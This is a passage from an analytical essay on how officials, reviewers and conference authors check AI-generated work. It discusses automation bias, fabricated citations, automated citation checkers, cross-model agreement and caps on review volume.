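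*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports a similar pattern. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who are paid by the task, which gives them an incentive to hurry. The physicians in Pakistan may also have tried less hard with fictitious patients than they would have with real ones.

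In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told some participants that someone would review how they had used AI. Those participants followed the AI's recommendations about 10% less often than the others and performed worse, although their pay depended only on performance. Holding staff accountable for using AI could therefore make them reject good output, so Salvagnini's approach of holding them accountable for the outcome is better.

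The reply is harder to defend for conference authors, who put their names on their papers. ICLR told them that they were "ultimately responsible" for a language model's output and that it would reject papers with invented references, but some still submitted such papers. The threat may have seemed remote until ACL rejected more than 100 already accepted papers in 2026. It will take another year or two of counts to learn whether those rejections changed authors' habits.

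None of these experiments tested whether named people correct the record. In one case on GPTZero's list, a paper's authors explained that they had made a mistake in generating a reference and supplied the correct one, which GPTZero published. The White House also replaced the invented references in the children's health report, but no named author has explained how the invented ones got there.

Green's argument was mainly about algorithms that make judgments about people, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can look up the right answer. An official can look up a citation, so she has a good chance of checking it successfully if she has a reason to. But when the problem is a missing study, a subtle coding error or a summary of files she never saw, a stronger incentive mostly makes her more anxious. Green seems right about those cases, and an agency that names her as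 responsible without giving her the time or means to check is creating the situation Elish described.

### How long knowledge of a tool lasts

What an official learns about a tool's weaknesses quickly goes out of date. While He and colleagues were collecting data, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who needed two months to learn where one model failed would barely have finished before the next was released.

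Some skill at getting work out of the tool evidently carries over from one release to the next. The developers' output kept growing through about nine months of use, across those releases. Nobody measured whether they also got better at spotting the tool's errors.

As with Elsa, knowing how language models generally fail stays useful longer than knowing how often a particular model fails. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that they fabricated between 14% and 95% of their citations, depending on the model. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this either, since *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that improvement depended on the provider.

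Improvement can also make people careless. In another experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Mollick describes, recruiters with high-quality AI became lazier and less skilled in their own judgment. That is not always a net loss:

errors released = the tool's error rate × the share that the checker misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool gets 10% of its claims wrong and a careful official catches 60% of those errors, so she releases errors in 4% of claims. Her agency then switches to a model that is wrong 2% of the time. She relaxes and catches only 20% of its errors, but now releases errors in just 1.6% of claims. A better tool can easily result in fewer released errors even when the official checks less carefully. However, the remaining errors may be the serious ones, and she will be out of practice if she has to switch to a weaker tool.

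### Comparing the remedies

An agency can test a model on its own tasks and tell staff how often it fails. No experiment appears to have tested whether staff then check better. The closest evidence is the 7.6-point gain from accuracy ratings in the 2026 trial and the consultants' inability to judge the tool for themselves. An agency could also test how well its staff catch errors. Biro's design needed only 20 doctors and 18 drafts, four with known errors, and a USGS science center could repeat it in an afternoon with paragraphs about groundwater. Because the agency chooses the errors, the result would depend less on the current model than an error rate does.

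**Automated citation checks** have the best evidence of any remedy. ACL used one to stop more than 100 papers, and Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper. NeurIPS 2026 also ran one and passed the results to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026). Human review is essential because ICLR reported a significant rate of false positives from its check, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). *HALLMARK* also notes that developers release many of these tools without a common test.

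False alarms also limit how an agency can use the results. In Sakai and colleagues' data, 77% of papers with four or more suspect references did contain nonexistent references, compared with only 5% of papers with one suspect. An agency that pursued only the papers with the most suspects would miss most of the problem, because papers with one or two made up two thirds of all those with nonexistent references. Government reports would probably cause more false alarms than conference papers, because they cite old maps, field notes and internal reports that no database lists. None of these checks can detect a real study cited for a claim it doesn't support.

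**Using other AI models as checkers** can work well. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* examined 69,557 citations from ten models. Only 16.5% were accurate overall, but 95.6% were accurate when at least three models gave the same citation. Models tend to invent different papers, so they seldom agree on one that doesn't exist. Still, if errors were independent, a report with 40 such citations would have an 83% chance of containing at least one inaccurate citation (1 − 0.956⁴⁰). Models are also more likely to agree on famous papers than on the one recent study of a particular aquifer. Looking up each citation takes less work and is more reliable than comparing models.

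For judgments that nobody can look up, the 2026 trial is more encouraging, because its traffic light came from three other language models. But the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. They might well share natural errors that come from similar training data. A second AI can also replace people, as it partly did at the software company, and it gives those who use it more to read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid.

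**Limits on volume** have only indirect support, since no experiment has compared reviewers with and without a cap. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer. A cap can still leave room for output to grow. At the software company, reviewers originally commented on 39 of every 100 changes. When output tripled, they commented on about 65 changes for every 39 before, which would have been enough for 167 changes at the original rate of 39%. The company could therefore have increased its output by two thirds without reducing the share that a person had read closely enough to comment on.
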